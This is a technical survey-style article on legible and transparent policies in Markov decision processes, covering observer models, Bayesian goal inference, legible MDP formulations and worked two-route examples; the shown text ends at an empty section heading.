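# Legible and transparent policies in Markov decision processes and reinforcement learning

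## What makes a policy legible

Legibility is the degree to which an observer can infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, quickly and correctly. In robotics, the term describes arm movements that show which object a robot is about to grasp. A legible policy extends this idea from single movements to the choice of action in every situation. The agent picks actions that complete its task and also let an observer tell early on which of several goals it is pursuing. People who share a workspace or a road with a machine need this information while it is still acting, because an explanation afterwards comes too late for them to step aside or help.

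The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. It consists of states, actions, the probability that each action in a state leads to each next state, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state or after every history. The Q-value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards:

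Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum is over next states s′, and V(s′) is the best expected return from s′. In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q-value, regardless of who is watching.

A policy's legibility depends on an observer who watches the agent and tries to infer its goal. The observer has a list of candidate goals, which may be places, reward functions or types of agent, and does not know which one is true. The observer's belief assigns a probability to each candidate. Bayes' rule updates the belief by multiplying each probability by the probability that an agent with that goal would have behaved as this one just did, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one. The agent cannot see the observer's belief, so it uses an observer model, which is an assumption about how the observer turns behaviour into belief.

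Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal, and starts by characterising all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. There can be many of these, so optimal behaviour can be poor evidence about an agent's goal. The observer of a legible agent solves a small IRL problem over a short list of candidate reward functions, and the agent tries to make that problem easy.

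### Legible and predictable motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that legibility and predictability are different properties and often conflict, because they rest on inferences in opposite directions. A movement is legible if an observer who sees part of it can work out the goal, and predictable if an observer who already knows the goal can anticipate the movement. Roboticists had previously assumed that a robot that moves as people expect would thereby make its intentions clear.

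When a robot arm reaches for one of two objects that are close together, the predictable path goes straight to the target, but much of that path would suit reaching for the other object almost as well. A path that swings wide, away from the wrong object, is more legible because it makes the target clear early, though an observer who knew the target would not expect it. When only one goal could explain the movement, the predictable path is also legible.

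The mathematics starts from what the observer expects. In the fuller account by Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, the observer expects efficiency, and a cost function C measures it (path length, for instance). Costly paths are possible in the observer's eyes but exponentially less likely: a path has probability proportional to exp(−C). If the goal is G, the probability of seeing a given opening stretch is then the share of all paths from the start S to G that begin with that stretch, each path weighted in this way. Adding up every path is hard, so the method lets the cheapest path stand in for the rest. Bayes' rule then gives

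P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−[C(path so far) + D(x, G) − D(S, G)])

where x is the robot's present position and D(x, G) is the cost of the cheapest path from x to G. The square bracket measures a detour: how much more the robot will have spent by the time it reaches G than if it had gone there directly. A goal that would make the path so far a long detour loses probability. One consequence is easy to miss. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels, and for a given start the belief depends only on where the robot is now and not on how it got there.

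The legibility score of a path averages the probability of the true goal along the way and gives more weight to the early part. With steps in place of continuous time, and with a weight of T − t at time t on a path that lasts T steps, it reads

Legibility = Σ (T − t) P(true goal | path up to t) / Σ (T − t)

The predictability score is just exp(−C) for the whole path, so the cheapest path always wins.

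A planner that maximises the legibility score produces exaggerated movements like those in animation, even though the score doesn't explicitly reward exaggeration. The closer together the goals are, the wider the path swings. If the true goal lies between two others, however, the straight path is the most legible, because a swing to either side would suggest a neighbouring goal. The score also places no limit on exaggeration. Dragan and Srinivasa prove in *Generating Legible Motion* that, in some layouts, the optimisation can make a path arbitrarily unpredictable. People watching such a path begin to suspect that the robot is heading for neither goal.

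These measures all depend on C, which is a guess about what someone else expects. For a two-armed robot called HERB, Dragan and Srinivasa compared a direct reach with an exaggerated one that scored higher on legibility (0.67 against 0.63) and lower on predictability (0.42 against 0.54). Across the characters they tested, viewers tended to name the goal sooner from the legible paths. But viewers found HERB's exaggerated reach no less expected than the direct one, and five newcomers each gave a different answer when asked how HERB would move.

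Later work on planning defines the terms differently. In Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a plan is explicable if it is close to some plan the observer expects, which is roughly what Dragan and colleagues mean by predictable. In the book, a plan is predictable if its first steps leave few ways to finish it. A roundabout plan can therefore be predictable in the book's sense if its first steps leave only one continuation, and still be inexplicable.

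### The two-route example

A small example shows the conflict. An agent starts at S, with a junction, J, one step away in one direction and a side door, L, one step away in another. From J, separate branches lead to goals A and B, each three steps away. Behind L, a four-step passage leads only to A. The agent can reverse any move, each move costs 1, there is no discounting, and the true goal is A. The observer knows the layout and initially considers A and B equally likely.

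| First move | Q-value if the goal is A | Q-value if the goal is B | Belief in A after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| To J | −4 | −4 | 0.50 |
| To L | −5 | −6 | 0.73 |

Each Q-value is the negative of the number of steps to the goal. Both goals are four steps away via J. Goal A takes five steps via L, and goal B takes six because the agent has to go back out the door and start again.

So the optimal first move is to J whichever goal the agent has, which is exactly why the move is uninformative. It is no detour for A and no detour for B, and the formula for motion leaves the belief at 0.50. The move to L is a detour of one step for an agent bound for A and of two steps for an agent bound for B. The odds become exp(−1) to exp(−2), and the belief in A rises to 0.73. (An observer who takes the agent to be Boltzmann-rational, and judges each action against the others open to it in that state,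 arrives at somewhat different figures.)

On the direct route through J, the observer's belief that the goal is A is 0.50 at the start and 0.50 at J, then rises to 0.88 and 0.98 as the agent walks down the branch to A. On the route through L, it goes from 0.50 to 0.73, 0.95, 0.99 and nearly 1. The legibility scores are 0.62 for the route through J and 0.75 for the route through L. An observer who knew the goal would think the route through L less likely than the direct one by a factor of e, about 2.7. The extra step through L helps mostly at the beginning, because one step past J already raises the belief to 0.88 on the direct route. If the observer has nothing to decide until the third step, the route through L is hardly worth taking.

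A policy can sometimes be legible without being less efficient. *Guess what I'm doing* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2022) shows a maze in which one of the shortest routes to B runs through A, so someone watching the first moves could easily take A for the goal. Another route, just as short, turns away from A early. An ordinary solver has no reason to prefer either route, but a legible policy chooses the second.

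### From paths to policies

A path fixes a single line of behaviour in advance, whereas a policy gives an action for every state the agent might reach. The difference matters when outcomes are random. In the example maze in Miura and Zilberstein's *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, a moving agent veers left or right with probability 0.15 each. Suppose that in the two-route example a slip on the way to L could land the agent at J. The legible path doesn't pass through J, so it gives no action there. A policy must give one, and the sensible choice is to head down the branch to A, which takes three steps and reveals the goal on the first, while going back for the side door would take six.

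A policy that maximises only legibility may also fail to respond to events outside the agent's control. *Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2020) describes a driver who accelerates towards an intersection to show an oncoming driver, who wants to turn left, that the first car will not yield. If the car in front then slows down, the accelerating driver may not stop under such a policy.

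One policy can produce many courses of behaviour, some of which may be clear and others confusing. Sreedharan and colleagues make this point about plans and policies generally, and note that most work has scored single observed behaviours. The natural score for a policy is an average over all the behaviours it might produce, weighted by their probability, but a policy with a good average can still produce misleading runs.

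Miura and Zilberstein state as a general result that the best legible action depends on the observer's current belief. If the observer in the two-route example gave A a probability of 0.99 before the agent moved, using the side door would add a step and barely improve legibility. A stationary policy, which depends only on the current state, may therefore be unable to choose the best action. The agent may need a policy that depends on the history or includes the observer's belief in the state.

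Faria and colleagues instead score each state-action pair by itself, according to how strongly it indicates the true goal, reasoning that an agent's action in an MDP state does not depend on what came before. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) describes the same scheme in its study of teams. The premise is reasonable for the agent, but observers remember earlier steps, and the evidence from those steps adds up. The scheme therefore models the observer somewhat less accurately, but it makes planning much easier.

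For physical motion, a designer can usually assume that people expect something close to a straight line. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that general tasks have no such default, and that the designer may have to learn what people expect. In an MDP, Q-values replace the path costs used for motion. They measure how good an action would be under each candidate goal, and so how much it would surprise an observer who believed that goal was the true one.

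Some tasks have no goal location. In *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, Persiani and Hellström (2022) built a simulated tunnel scattered with coloured cells. The agent earns +1 on cells of its own colour, loses 10 for hitting an obstacle, and gets no reward or penalty on cells of other colours. An observer can more easily see which colour the agent is collecting if it avoids the others. Persiani and Hellström therefore call a policy legible if an observer can distinguish it from a set of other policies, a definition that *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) keeps. With this definition, the designer also doesn't have to define a distance between states, which is simple for a robot arm in ordinary space but can be hard elsewhere.

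Miura and Zilberstein call the candidates types, which can include capabilities as well as purposes. In one of their examples, an observer doubts whether an agent can handle an oddly shaped block, so the agent picks the block up and puts it down again to show that it can.

### What a designer has to decide

The designer first has to specify which candidate goals the observer considers, how likely the observer thinks each one is at the start, and how the agent's behaviour changes those beliefs. The figure of 0.73 at the side door depends entirely on these choices. An observer who did not know where the passage led would think the agent was moving away from both goals.

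The designer next chooses the objective: what the agent should get the observer to believe, how soon, and how much task reward it may give up to do so. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) searches for the most legible plan among those that reach the true goal. Some such limit is necessary because, as Miura and Zilberstein show, a policy that maximises legibility alone can be arbitrarily bad at the task. In the two-route example, the designer decides whether letting the observer work out the goal sooner is worth one more step.

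The designer can choose a method after specifying an observer and an objective. If the objective depends on the observer's changing belief, the planner has to track that belief, and the computation required grows quickly. If the reward for each state and action is fixed in advance, the problem is an ordinary MDP that standard solvers can handle. When the agent learns by trial and error, the designer can add a legibility term to what it learns or to how it picks actions.

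The last step is to test the policy, and it is easy to make the test too lenient. A policy will tend to appear legible to a simulated observer that shares the planner's assumptions, since the planner optimised for that observer. Testing with an IRL program that uses a different model of behaviour is more demanding, as is testing with people, who may not think about the agent as the designer assumed.

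## Choosing a model of the observer

The observer model behind most legible planners comes from cognitive science. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people infer goals by running a model of planning in reverse. The observer imagines an MDP for each candidate goal g and works out how an agent with that goal would probably behave. The imagined agent is Boltzmann-rational, so it usually picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones:

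π(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a; g)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; g))

Q(s, a; g) is the Q-value of action a if the goal is g, and the sum is over every action a′ available in state s. β is how rational the observer assumes the agent is. At β = 0, the observer considers every action equally likely, and as β grows, the observer increasingly expects the best action.

Suppose the observer sees the agent take action a in state s and arrive in s′. Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

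b′(g) ∝ b(g) × π(a | s, g) × P(s′ | s, a, g)

The last factor usually cancels, because actions have the same effects whatever the goal. It matters if the candidates differ in ability, as a strong robot and a weak one would. Miura and Zilberstein also give a version for an observer who sees where the agent ends up but not what it tried to do. That observer has to add up all the actions that could have led there:

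b′(g) ∝ b(g) × Σ π(a | s, g) P(s′ | s, a, g)

In the two-route example, with β = 1, an agent bound for A goes to J with probability 0.731 and to L with probability 0.269. For an agent bound for B, the probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119. If the observer starts with equal priors, its belief that the agent is bound for A is 0.731 / (0.731 + 0.881) = 0.454 after the move to J, and 0.269 / (0.269 + 0.119) = 0.693 after the move to L.

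The move to J now counts slightly against A, whereas the path-cost formula for motion left the belief at 0.50. The side door was a decent alternative for an agent bound for A but a worse one for an agent bound for B, so passing it up is less surprising if the agent is bound for B. One further step towards A brings the belief to 0.860 if it is down the branch from J, or to 0.933 if it is along the passage from L.

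Other values of β give quite different figures:

| β | After J | After J and one step down the branch | After L | After L and one step along the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.460 | 0.698 | 0.584 | 0.765 |
| 1 | 0.454 | 0.860 | 0.693 | 0.933 |
| 2 | 0.473 | 0.980 | 0.869 | 0.997 |

At β = 2, using the side door helps the observer a great deal on the first move but very little by the second, because a single step down the branch is already almost conclusive evidence. At β = 0.5, nothing the agent does in two moves gives the observer strong evidence.

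Moves in this example always succeed, so seeing the action gives the observer the same information as seeing the next state. This would change if one in five attempts to reach L landed the agent at J instead. At β = 1, an observer who saw the action in a failed attempt would put the belief in A at 0.65. An observer who saw only the arrival at J would put it at 0.46, because they would not know that the agent had tried to reach L.

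### How well the model matches people

Baker and colleagues tested the idea with animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with up to three marked goals. In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 clips that stopped partway and rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw one or more complete paths and predicted which route the same agent would take from a new starting place.

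Baker and colleagues compared several models of the observer. One assumes a single fixed goal, another allows the goal to change, and another allows a stop on the way to the final goal. They also tried a simple rule that uses only the latest move. The table gives the correlations with people's answers, cross-validated to avoid unfairly favoring the more flexible models.

| What the observer assumes | Goal so far | Goal at an earlier point | Future route |
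|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| There may be a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Only the latest move matters | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

Papers on legible planning often cite this study as evidence that people reason like a Boltzmann observer. However, legible planners normally use the observer in the first row, which did worst in all three experiments. The simple rule also had a correlation of 0.96 in the first experiment, so a high correlation there is weak evidence for a more complex model. Better evidence comes from a subset of clips in which the latest moves were ambiguous but the whole path was not. When the dot had gone around a wall instead of through a gap that led straight to B, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. All the planning models reproduced this preference, but the simple rule did not.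 The same inference gives the belief of 0.454 after the move to J.

The fixed-goal observer went wrong mainly when the dot seemed to head for one goal and then turned towards another. People changed their guess at once, but the model still gave weight to the earlier movement. A legible agent that keeps one goal rarely causes such reversals, so the planner's simpler observer may do less harm than the table suggests, though it will still overrate early signals. Suppose the observer assumes a one-in-four chance after each move that the agent redraws its goal from A and B. At β = 1, the beliefs after two moves become 0.865 through J and 0.918 through L, so the side door's lead shrinks by almost a third.

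Intermediate stops are harder to handle, because a detour meant to make the agent's goal legible can look like a visit to another destination. In the third experiment, people were more likely to infer an intermediate destination when the detour was large, and even more likely when paths from different starting points passed through the same place. An agent that uses the side door every day to make its goal clear may therefore lead its colleagues to think it wants something behind that door.

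### Goals, priors and rationality

The designer has to guess what the observer is wondering about when choosing which goals to include. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) tested this choice by having 45 people repeatedly walk past an oncoming robot in a hallway two metres wide. One controller used the two ends of the hallway as the candidate goals, while others used passing on the left and passing on the right.

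The robot that signalled its destination went straight down the hallway, since that was the clearest way to show which end it was heading for. People rated its competence at 4.62 on a nine-point scale, against 5.05 for a robot with no legibility term, but the difference was not significant. The two controllers that signalled a passing side and adapted it to the walker scored 5.66 and 5.75. A controller that signalled a side chosen in advance scored no better than the robot with no legibility term, but people walked more smoothly around it than around the destination-signalling robot. Using passing sides rather than destinations as the candidates therefore helped people's movement, while much of the gain in their opinion of the robot seems to have come from adapting the side to the walker.

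If the observer model leaves out a goal that the observer considers possible, a move meant to signal the agent's goal can mislead the observer. Suppose the observer in the two-route example also thinks the agent might want a charger one step beyond L, and considers all three goals equally likely. At β = 1, the move to L lowers the observer's belief in A from 0.33 to 0.21 and raises its belief in the charger to 0.69. A planner whose observer model omits the charger would make this move and score it as a success.

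The prior has a similar effect. If the observer initially gives A a probability of only 0.2, the move to L raises it to 0.36, but a planner that assumes equal priors would calculate 0.69. The agent may then stop signalling too soon. If the observer initially gives a goal zero probability, it stays at zero whatever the agent does.

In Miura and Zilberstein's legible MDP, the designer has to supply the prior and β. β has no natural value, because it multiplies Q-values and so depends on the units of reward. Miura and Zilberstein used β = 1 for mazes and blocks but 0.25 for a vehicle at a crosswalk, where the differences in value were much larger. Baker and colleagues' three experiments used similar mazes and the same kind of costs, but the best model in each fit best with a different β: 2, 0.5 and 5. People seemed to expect a noisier agent when the instructions said that scientists weren't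 sure how it chose where to go, or when the judgement was harder.

A planner that sets β too high expects a single hint to persuade the observer, so it returns to efficient behaviour while the observer is still unsure. If β is too low, the planner may keep signalling for several steps after the observer has understood. It may also decide not to signal because the expected gain is too small. On the first move of the two-route example, choosing L over J adds 0.40 to the belief in A at β = 2 but only 0.12 at β = 0.5.

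Goyal and colleagues use the same parameter to represent attention, treating its inverse, 1/β, as the pedestrian's inattention, so a fully distracted person considers every intention equally likely. In a second study of 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted walkers move smoothly, although the walkers' ratings did not consistently reflect this. The formula represents distraction only roughly, because a low β weakens all the evidence equally, whereas someone looking at a phone misses some moves entirely and sees others perfectly well. Representing this calls for a planner that models limited sight.

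### Adding a random agent

A Boltzmann observer that considers only goals A and B must interpret every action as an attempt to reach one of them. Even if the behaviour is unlikely under both goals, the observer's belief shifts towards the one that makes it more likely. People can also conclude that a robot has no goal in mind, as some did in *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), a study of people watching robots that were still learning.

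Miura and Zilberstein allow for this by adding a candidate type that acts at random. In their maze, a purely legible agent swings well away from the wrong goal, which raises the probability the observer assigns to the random type. When the reward also penalises that belief, the agent makes a smaller detour.

In the two-route example, including a random agent among the observer's hypotheses can reverse the choice of route. With β = 1 and equal priors on A, B and the random agent, the observer puts 0.56 on the random agent and 0.30 on A after the move to L. After the move to J, the belief in A is 0.35, so the direct route does better even on the first move. With a prior of 0.1 on the random agent and the rest split equally between the goals, the belief in A is higher on the route through L after one move (0.54 against 0.42) but lower after two (0.74 against 0.81). Without the random agent in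 the observer model, a planner cannot account for its exaggerated behaviour looking broken.

### What the observer knows about the task

The observer's Q-values depend on how the observer models the world. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* describes the planner's task as second-order theory of mind, in which the robot reasons about what the observer thinks the robot is trying to do. A function translates the robot's version of the task into the version the observer uses to interpret the robot, and the planner measures legibility in the observer's version. If the two versions differ too much, the observer may find the robot's plans illegible, and the robot may have to explain itself. The method avoids the hardest cases by assuming that every plan has exactly one valid description in the observer's version.

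In the two-route example, suppose the robot plans legible moves using a map that shows the passage behind L as open, but the observer believes the passage is a dead end. The move to L then looks equally wasteful for both goals, so the observer's belief stays at 0.50 after that step and the next. If the observer also considers a random agent, with equal priors, its belief in that agent rises to 0.68 after the first step and 0.90 after the second.

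The same problem arises with bodies and physical effects. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) presents an observer model that includes the agent's limbs, imprecise movement and a simulation of gravity. In one block-building task, removing a single block lets the blocks above it fall into their final positions. An observer model without gravity cannot identify that move as efficient. Across tasks with blocks and obstacle courses, the full model matched people's judgements better than simple geometric rules, a version without the physics, and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5. For a robot that handles objects, path length alone may therefore be a poor predictor of what an observer finds sensible.

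Differences can also come from attention, since people may plan with only part of a scene in mind. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers such biases from driving behaviour, but has so far recovered them only from simulated drivers. It also cites earlier theory on IRL, in which a wrong model of how the world responds to actions produced systematic errors. More observations of the same kind would not necessarily correct an observer whose model is wrong in this way.

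### Whether the observer expects a signal

These calculations all assume that the observer believes the agent is acting as if nobody were watching. Researchers on goal recognition call this the keyhole setting. A legible agent breaks this assumption because it chooses actions for their effect on the observer. The human evidence from Baker and colleagues comes from something close to the keyhole setting. Participants thought they were watching videos of aliens that scientists had collected, and had no reason to suspect that the aliens were acting for an audience.

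An observer who does expect signals draws different conclusions. In the two-route example, such an observer might reason that an agent bound for A would always use the side door to make its goal clear, and that an agent bound for B would go to J. The observer would then conclude from the move to L that the goal is A. If the planner wrongly assumed that the observer did not expect signals, the mistake is harmless here, because the signal works better than predicted.

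Once people have learned to expect signals from a machine, its ordinary efficient behaviour can mislead them. If an agent bound for A is in a hurry and goes to J instead of signalling, the observer becomes certain that the goal is B, whereas the planner's model predicted that the observer would assign A a probability of 0.454.

An observer who suspects deception can reverse the usual inference. In Miura and Zilberstein's example, an agent heads towards Y to hide its interest in X, and the suspicious observer concludes that the goal is X. Their framework accepts any rule for updating beliefs, including one in which the observer reasons about the agent's reasoning. A designer who chooses such a rule has to decide how many rounds of this reasoning to include.

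### Observers who expect limited planning

A Boltzmann-rational agent knows the value of every action but sometimes fails to take the best one. Real agents also often make mistakes because they didn't think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an observer who expects such mistakes. The observer assumes that the agent searches for a plan until it uses up a random budget of effort, carries out the partial plan it has found, and then plans again. The observer keeps several guesses about the agent's goal and current plan, and gives more weight to those that fit each new observation.

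The two observers differ in a maze where the agent needs keys to open doors and reach one of three coloured gems. In one run the agent picks up a key, sets off, and turns back for a second key that only the blue gem requires. People who saw this changed their guess to the blue gem. The Boltzmann observer still gave the yellow gem a high probability, because under its model undoing an earlier move is a fairly common mistake. Over ten runs, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, the limited-planning observer's beliefs correlated at 0.89 with the average judgements of eight people, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann observer.

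This was a pilot study, and its settings may have put the Boltzmann observer at a disadvantage. The observer used a noise setting of β = 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward only for reaching the goal. If that reward is 1, given once, all the Q-values lie between 0 and 1, so no action can be more than about 2.7 times as likely as another. A larger β might have closed some of the gap, but the observer would still have had no way to represent a plan that the agent abandons. A legible planner that uses the Boltzmann observer would tend to underrate turning back as a signal, and might add hints that people don't need.

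The limited-planning observer was fairly accurate even for agents that did not fit its assumptions. Three quarters of the way through the runs in the key maze, its top guess was right 73% of the time for agents of the kind it assumed, 79% for human players and 80% for optimal agents, but 58% for Boltzmann-rational ones. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) applies the same inference method. It fixed the noise setting at 0.5 in advance for all four experiments rather than fitting it to human behaviour, which avoids tailoring the model to the participants but leaves open whether another value would describe them better.

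Other recent work adds parameters to the observer model or builds it automatically. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) has separate rationality parameters for choosing a plan and carrying it out, so the observer can distinguish a clumsy agent with a good plan from a precise agent with a bad one. *AutoToM* (2025) proposes a model of the agent's mind for each question and adjusts it as needed, so the designer does not have to fix the list of mental states by hand. Other observers are trained directly on data. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) mentions observers that learn to predict which goal a person will infer, and some work on teams uses a recurrent network as the observer. A learned observer removes the need to choose β, but a planner that optimises against it may find behaviour that conveys the goal only to the network.

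## Choosing the objective and limiting its cost

Once a designer has chosen an observer model, the planner can treat the observer's belief as part of the situation and reward the agent for bringing it closer to the truth. In 2020 Miura and Zilberstein set this up as a legible MDP. The designer supplies an ordinary MDP, the candidate goals, the true goal, the observer's prior and β, and builds a second MDP from them:

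- Each state is a pair (s, b), where s is the state of the world and b is the observer's belief.
- The actions are those of the original MDP.
- An action moves the world from s to s′ with the original probabilities for the true goal, and Bayes' rule moves the belief from b to b′.
- The reward is −dist(b′, b*), where b* is certainty in the true goal (probability 1 for that goal and 0 for the others) and dist is any measure of the distance between two beliefs.
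- The discount factor, γ_L, may differ from the one in the original task.
- The agent starts in the original starting state, and the belief starts at the prior.

The agent no longer earns the task reward. That reward still determines the Q-values the observer uses to interpret actions, but finishing the task benefits the agent only if it persuades the observer of its goal. In one arrangement described by Miura and Zilberstein, the agent has an extra action, "declare", which it can take only at its goal and which ends the run. Declaring makes the observer completely certain of the goal. Ordinary actions alone never do, because a Boltzmann observer gives each of them some probability under every possible goal.

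In 2021 Miura and Zilberstein generalised the idea to the observer-aware MDP (OAMDP), which is a tuple ⟨S, A, T, γ, ι, Θ, B, R⟩. S, A, T, γ and ι are the states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor and starting state of an MDP without its reward. Θ is the set of candidate types, such as goals or capabilities. B is the observer model, a function that takes the history so far and returns a belief over Θ. R gives a reward for each combination of state, action and belief. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value of

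E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, B(hₜ)) ]

where hₜ is the history up to time t and the sum runs from t = 0 to a planning horizon H. The legible MDP is the case in which B is Bayes' rule with a Boltzmann-rational agent and R is minus the distance from the truth. A different R can reward the agent for inducing some other belief, or for making progress on the task.

This generality makes exact planning intractable in the worst case, because the reward depends on the whole history through the observer's belief. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) gets approximate answers by restricting the belief to a grid of values. Faria and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the reward in advance.

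### Measuring distance from the truth

In their experiments, Miura and Zilberstein used Euclidean distance, the square root of Σ (b(g) − b*(g))² over the candidate goals. With two goals, it equals √2 × (1 − b(A)) when A is the true goal. In the two-route example with β = 1, the distance is 0.707 before the agent moves, 0.773 after the move to J and 0.434 after the move to L.

A simpler reward is the probability the observer assigns to the true goal, b(A). With two goals, it ranks beliefs the same way as Euclidean distance. With three or more, the rankings can differ, because Euclidean distance also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong goals. If the observer gives A a probability of 0.5 and a single rival the rest, the distance from complete certainty is 0.71. If two rivals share the rest equally, it is 0.61. An agent with a Euclidean reward therefore earns more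 by spreading the remaining probability over several wrong goals, even if the observer is no surer of the right one. *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2024) also uses total variation distance, which equals 1 − b(A) when the target is complete certainty.

The sign of this reward matters. If the agent earns b(A) at every step, it collects more reward by prolonging the run once the observer is nearly sure. Using b(A) − 1 instead gives the agent a small penalty for every step at which the observer is still unsure.

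Both the 2020 and 2021 papers also suggest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two distributions p and q is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(g) log( p(g) / q(g) )

The order of the two distributions matters. The legible MDP writes the distance as dist(b′, b*), and in that order the formula divides the observer's probability for each wrong goal by zero. The divergence is infinite if any doubt remains at all. Since a Boltzmann observer always has some doubt before the declaration, every ordinary move would get the same reward of minus infinity, and the planner would have no way to compare them. In the other order, every term for a wrong goal vanishes and only one is left:

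KL(b* ‖ b′) = −log b′(A)

The usable reward is therefore the log of the observer's belief in the true goal.

| First move | Belief in A | Euclidean distance | −log of the belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| To J | 0.454 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| To L | 0.693 | 0.434 | 0.367 |

Both measures favour L here, but they differ most when the observer is badly mistaken. If the observer's belief in A falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the Euclidean distance barely changes (1.400 to 1.413), but the log penalty rises from 4.6 to 6.9. An agent with the log reward will therefore work harder to correct an observer who has almost ruled out the true goal.

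### Rewarding early clarity

The legible MDP adds up the penalties over the run. An agent that removes doubt early avoids the penalty at every later step, so early clarity lowers the total penalty even without discounting. A γ_L below 1 gives the first moves even more weight, and at γ_L = 0 only the next move matters. The agent would then reject a move that is ambiguous now but leads to a very clear one.

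MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2018), in *Action Selection for Transparent Planning*, instead divide the total by the number of steps. They also end the plan once the observer is convinced, meaning that the true goal's probability exceeds that of every other candidate by at least 1/n, where n is the number of candidate goals. If the true goal only had to be among the most probable, a plan with equal priors would end before the first action.

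The table applies these criteria to the two-route example, with β = 1. The middle row describes an agent that takes the direct route but goes back one step on the branch to A and then forward again.

| Behaviour | Sum of Euclidean distances | Average per move | Moves until A leads by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through J | 1.01 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Through J, with one step back | 1.23 | 0.21 | 2 |
| Through L | 0.55 | 0.11 | 2 |

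Stepping back wastes two moves and increases the observer's total doubt, but it lowers the average doubt per step because the observer is already fairly sure during the added steps. An objective that uses the average therefore needs a time penalty or a stopping rule like the one MacNally and colleagues use.

The side door gains nothing under the time-to-threshold criterion, because the belief in A reaches the threshold of 0.75 on the second move by either route. If the observer only needed to think A more likely than B, the route through L would achieve this in one move and the route through J in two. A threshold makes sense if the observer will act once reasonably sure, since the agent can get on with its task after reaching it. But the designer has to know roughly how sure the observer needs to be, and a small change in the threshold can change the best route.

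### Blocks, capability and looking purposeful

Miura and Zilberstein's blocks example applies the legible MDP to a task without paths. An agent stacks lettered blocks to spell ARMS, but the observer is unsure whether its goal is ARMS or RAMS. Each action costs 1. Picking up a block always works, but putting one down fails with probability 0.1 and drops the block on the table. The efficient first move is to unstack the S, but an agent spelling RAMS would do the same. With β = 1 and a horizon of ten steps, the most legible policy first puts R on top of A, which gives RAMS a higher cost than ARMS. As with the side door, this action would be a worse mistake for an agent with the other goal. A later paper, *Maximizing Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (2021), reports initial evidence that people interpret legible behaviour better.

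Changing the reward in the same world changes what the agent communicates. If R is the entropy of the observer's belief, which is highest when all the goals look equally likely, the agent hides its goal. In Miura and Zilberstein's example of an oddly shaped block, the agent's type is either "capable" or "incapable". Picking up the block has a cost of 3 instead of 1 for an incapable agent, so an agent that picks it up gives evidence that it is capable.

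Another reward makes behaviour explicable, meaning that the observer can find some reason for it. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, add a random agent to the observer's hypotheses and score a behaviour's explicability by the total probability of all the other hypotheses. In an OAMDP, the reward is then minus the observer's belief in the random agent. This reward doesn't depend on which goal the observer settles on, or whether the observer settles on one. In the two-route example, with equal priors on A, B and a random agent, the observer's belief in the random agent is 0.24 after the move to J and 0.56 after the move to L. An explicable agent therefore goes to J, even though the observer learns almost nothing about its goal from that move.

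Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate the conflict with an office robot that cannot move upwards. To show that it is fetching coffee, the robot takes a route from which it can no longer reach the mail. This makes its goal very clear to an observer who knows that coffee and mail are the only possibilities. Someone who has not ruled out other errands or a fault might think that the robot is going to empty the bin or has broken down. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI* (2021) points out that earlier work on legibility, including the legible MDP, had avoided this problem by assuming a prior of zero for the random agent.

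Including the random agent discourages exaggeration even with the Euclidean reward. With the same equal priors, the distance from certainty in A is 0.81 after the move to J and 0.91 after the move to L. Explicitly penalising the observer's belief that the agent is random strengthens this effect. A long detour lowers the reward more than a short one because every wasted step makes the behaviour less likely for an agent with a goal, but no less likely for a random one.

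### How much legibility can cost

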